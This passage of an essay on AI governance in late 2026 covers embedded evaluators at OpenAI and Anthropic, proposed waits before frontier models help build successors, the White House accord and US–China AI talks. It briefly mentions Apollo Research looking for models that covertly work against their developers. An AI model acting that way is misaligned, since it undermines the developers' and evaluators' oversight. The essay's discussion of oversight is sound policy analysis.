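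OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for mishandling company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). On 16 November OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models might covertly work against their developers. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

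In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. He seems right, since each assessor has a set task and receives what OpenAI thinks the task needs. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge, at least with METR. Evaluators cannot stop a training run at either company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such work might achieve little if the findings had little influence on companies' decisions.

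### Fourteen days or ninety

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) moves from proposals about evaluators to proposals for law. It calls on Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, and six legal waits of 60 to 90 days to about 12 to 18 months. Even these totals are upper limits, because a company can keep working with its older models while it waits. The legal version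 might therefore provide roughly the year Amodei hopes for, but the voluntary one could not.

OpenAI made its own appeal the same day for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI also called for proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose control of it. A public measure would help outsiders check such a limit, but no company has to stop at any particular level until someone sets a number.

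Others reject the whole approach. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had said nothing about controlling the officials who could stop AI. He also expected large companies to shape the rules to shut out competitors. His second objection applies less to a waiting period, which would bind only companies that train frontier models. Meanwhile, Freedom Bunker noted that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A pause by one or two companies gives the others time to catch up, as the clauses of 2025 and February 2026 anticipated.

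### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee to oversee them, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

The accord covers more of the leading American developers than any pause has. But it is voluntary, sets no limit on training and has no penalty for violations. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and intends to let it continue. A weak common standard can also make it easier for a company to abandon a stronger promise. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented its November assessments as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

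### The US–China dialogue

Four days before the companies signed, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In the vaguer Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

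Diplomats call steps like these confidence-building measures, which help rivals avoid misreading each other but do not limit what either can build. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war. In 1975, 35 countries agreed in Helsinki to give notice of large military exercises in Europe, and in 1986 they added the right to inspect them.

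The AI channel is less clearly defined than the 1971 agreement. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted in September that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose. The promise about military decisions is clearer, but an outsider could not easily check it, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target.

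Cold War experience suggests that such measures are useful but do not slow a race by themselves. American and Soviet leaders used the hotline during the 1967 Middle East war to avoid misunderstandings. But the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986, and the first limits on strategic missiles came nine years after the hotline. The partial test ban followed the hotline within two months, but diplomats had been discussing a ban for years and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The American and Chinese governments have had no comparable shock over AI.

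Both governments have also given reasons not to slow down. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put its lead over China at a year or more and said that people wanted to stop American progress because of that lead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen, he credited AI with great prosperity and opposed any "globalist regulation" that might "control or stifle" it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Trump treats the lead as something to protect, though a lead that large could be a reason to accept some delay, since the United States could slow down for a few months and still be ahead.

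Xi speaks more warmly of common rules, but he wants rules that spread AI rather than restrain it. He has promoted open-source models for developing countries and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". China also opposes American controls on the chips it needs to catch up. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries protested. Even Amodei, who wants talks with China on safety, would keep the export controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued in May that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. Chinese leaders therefore have some reason to distrust an American call for restraint.
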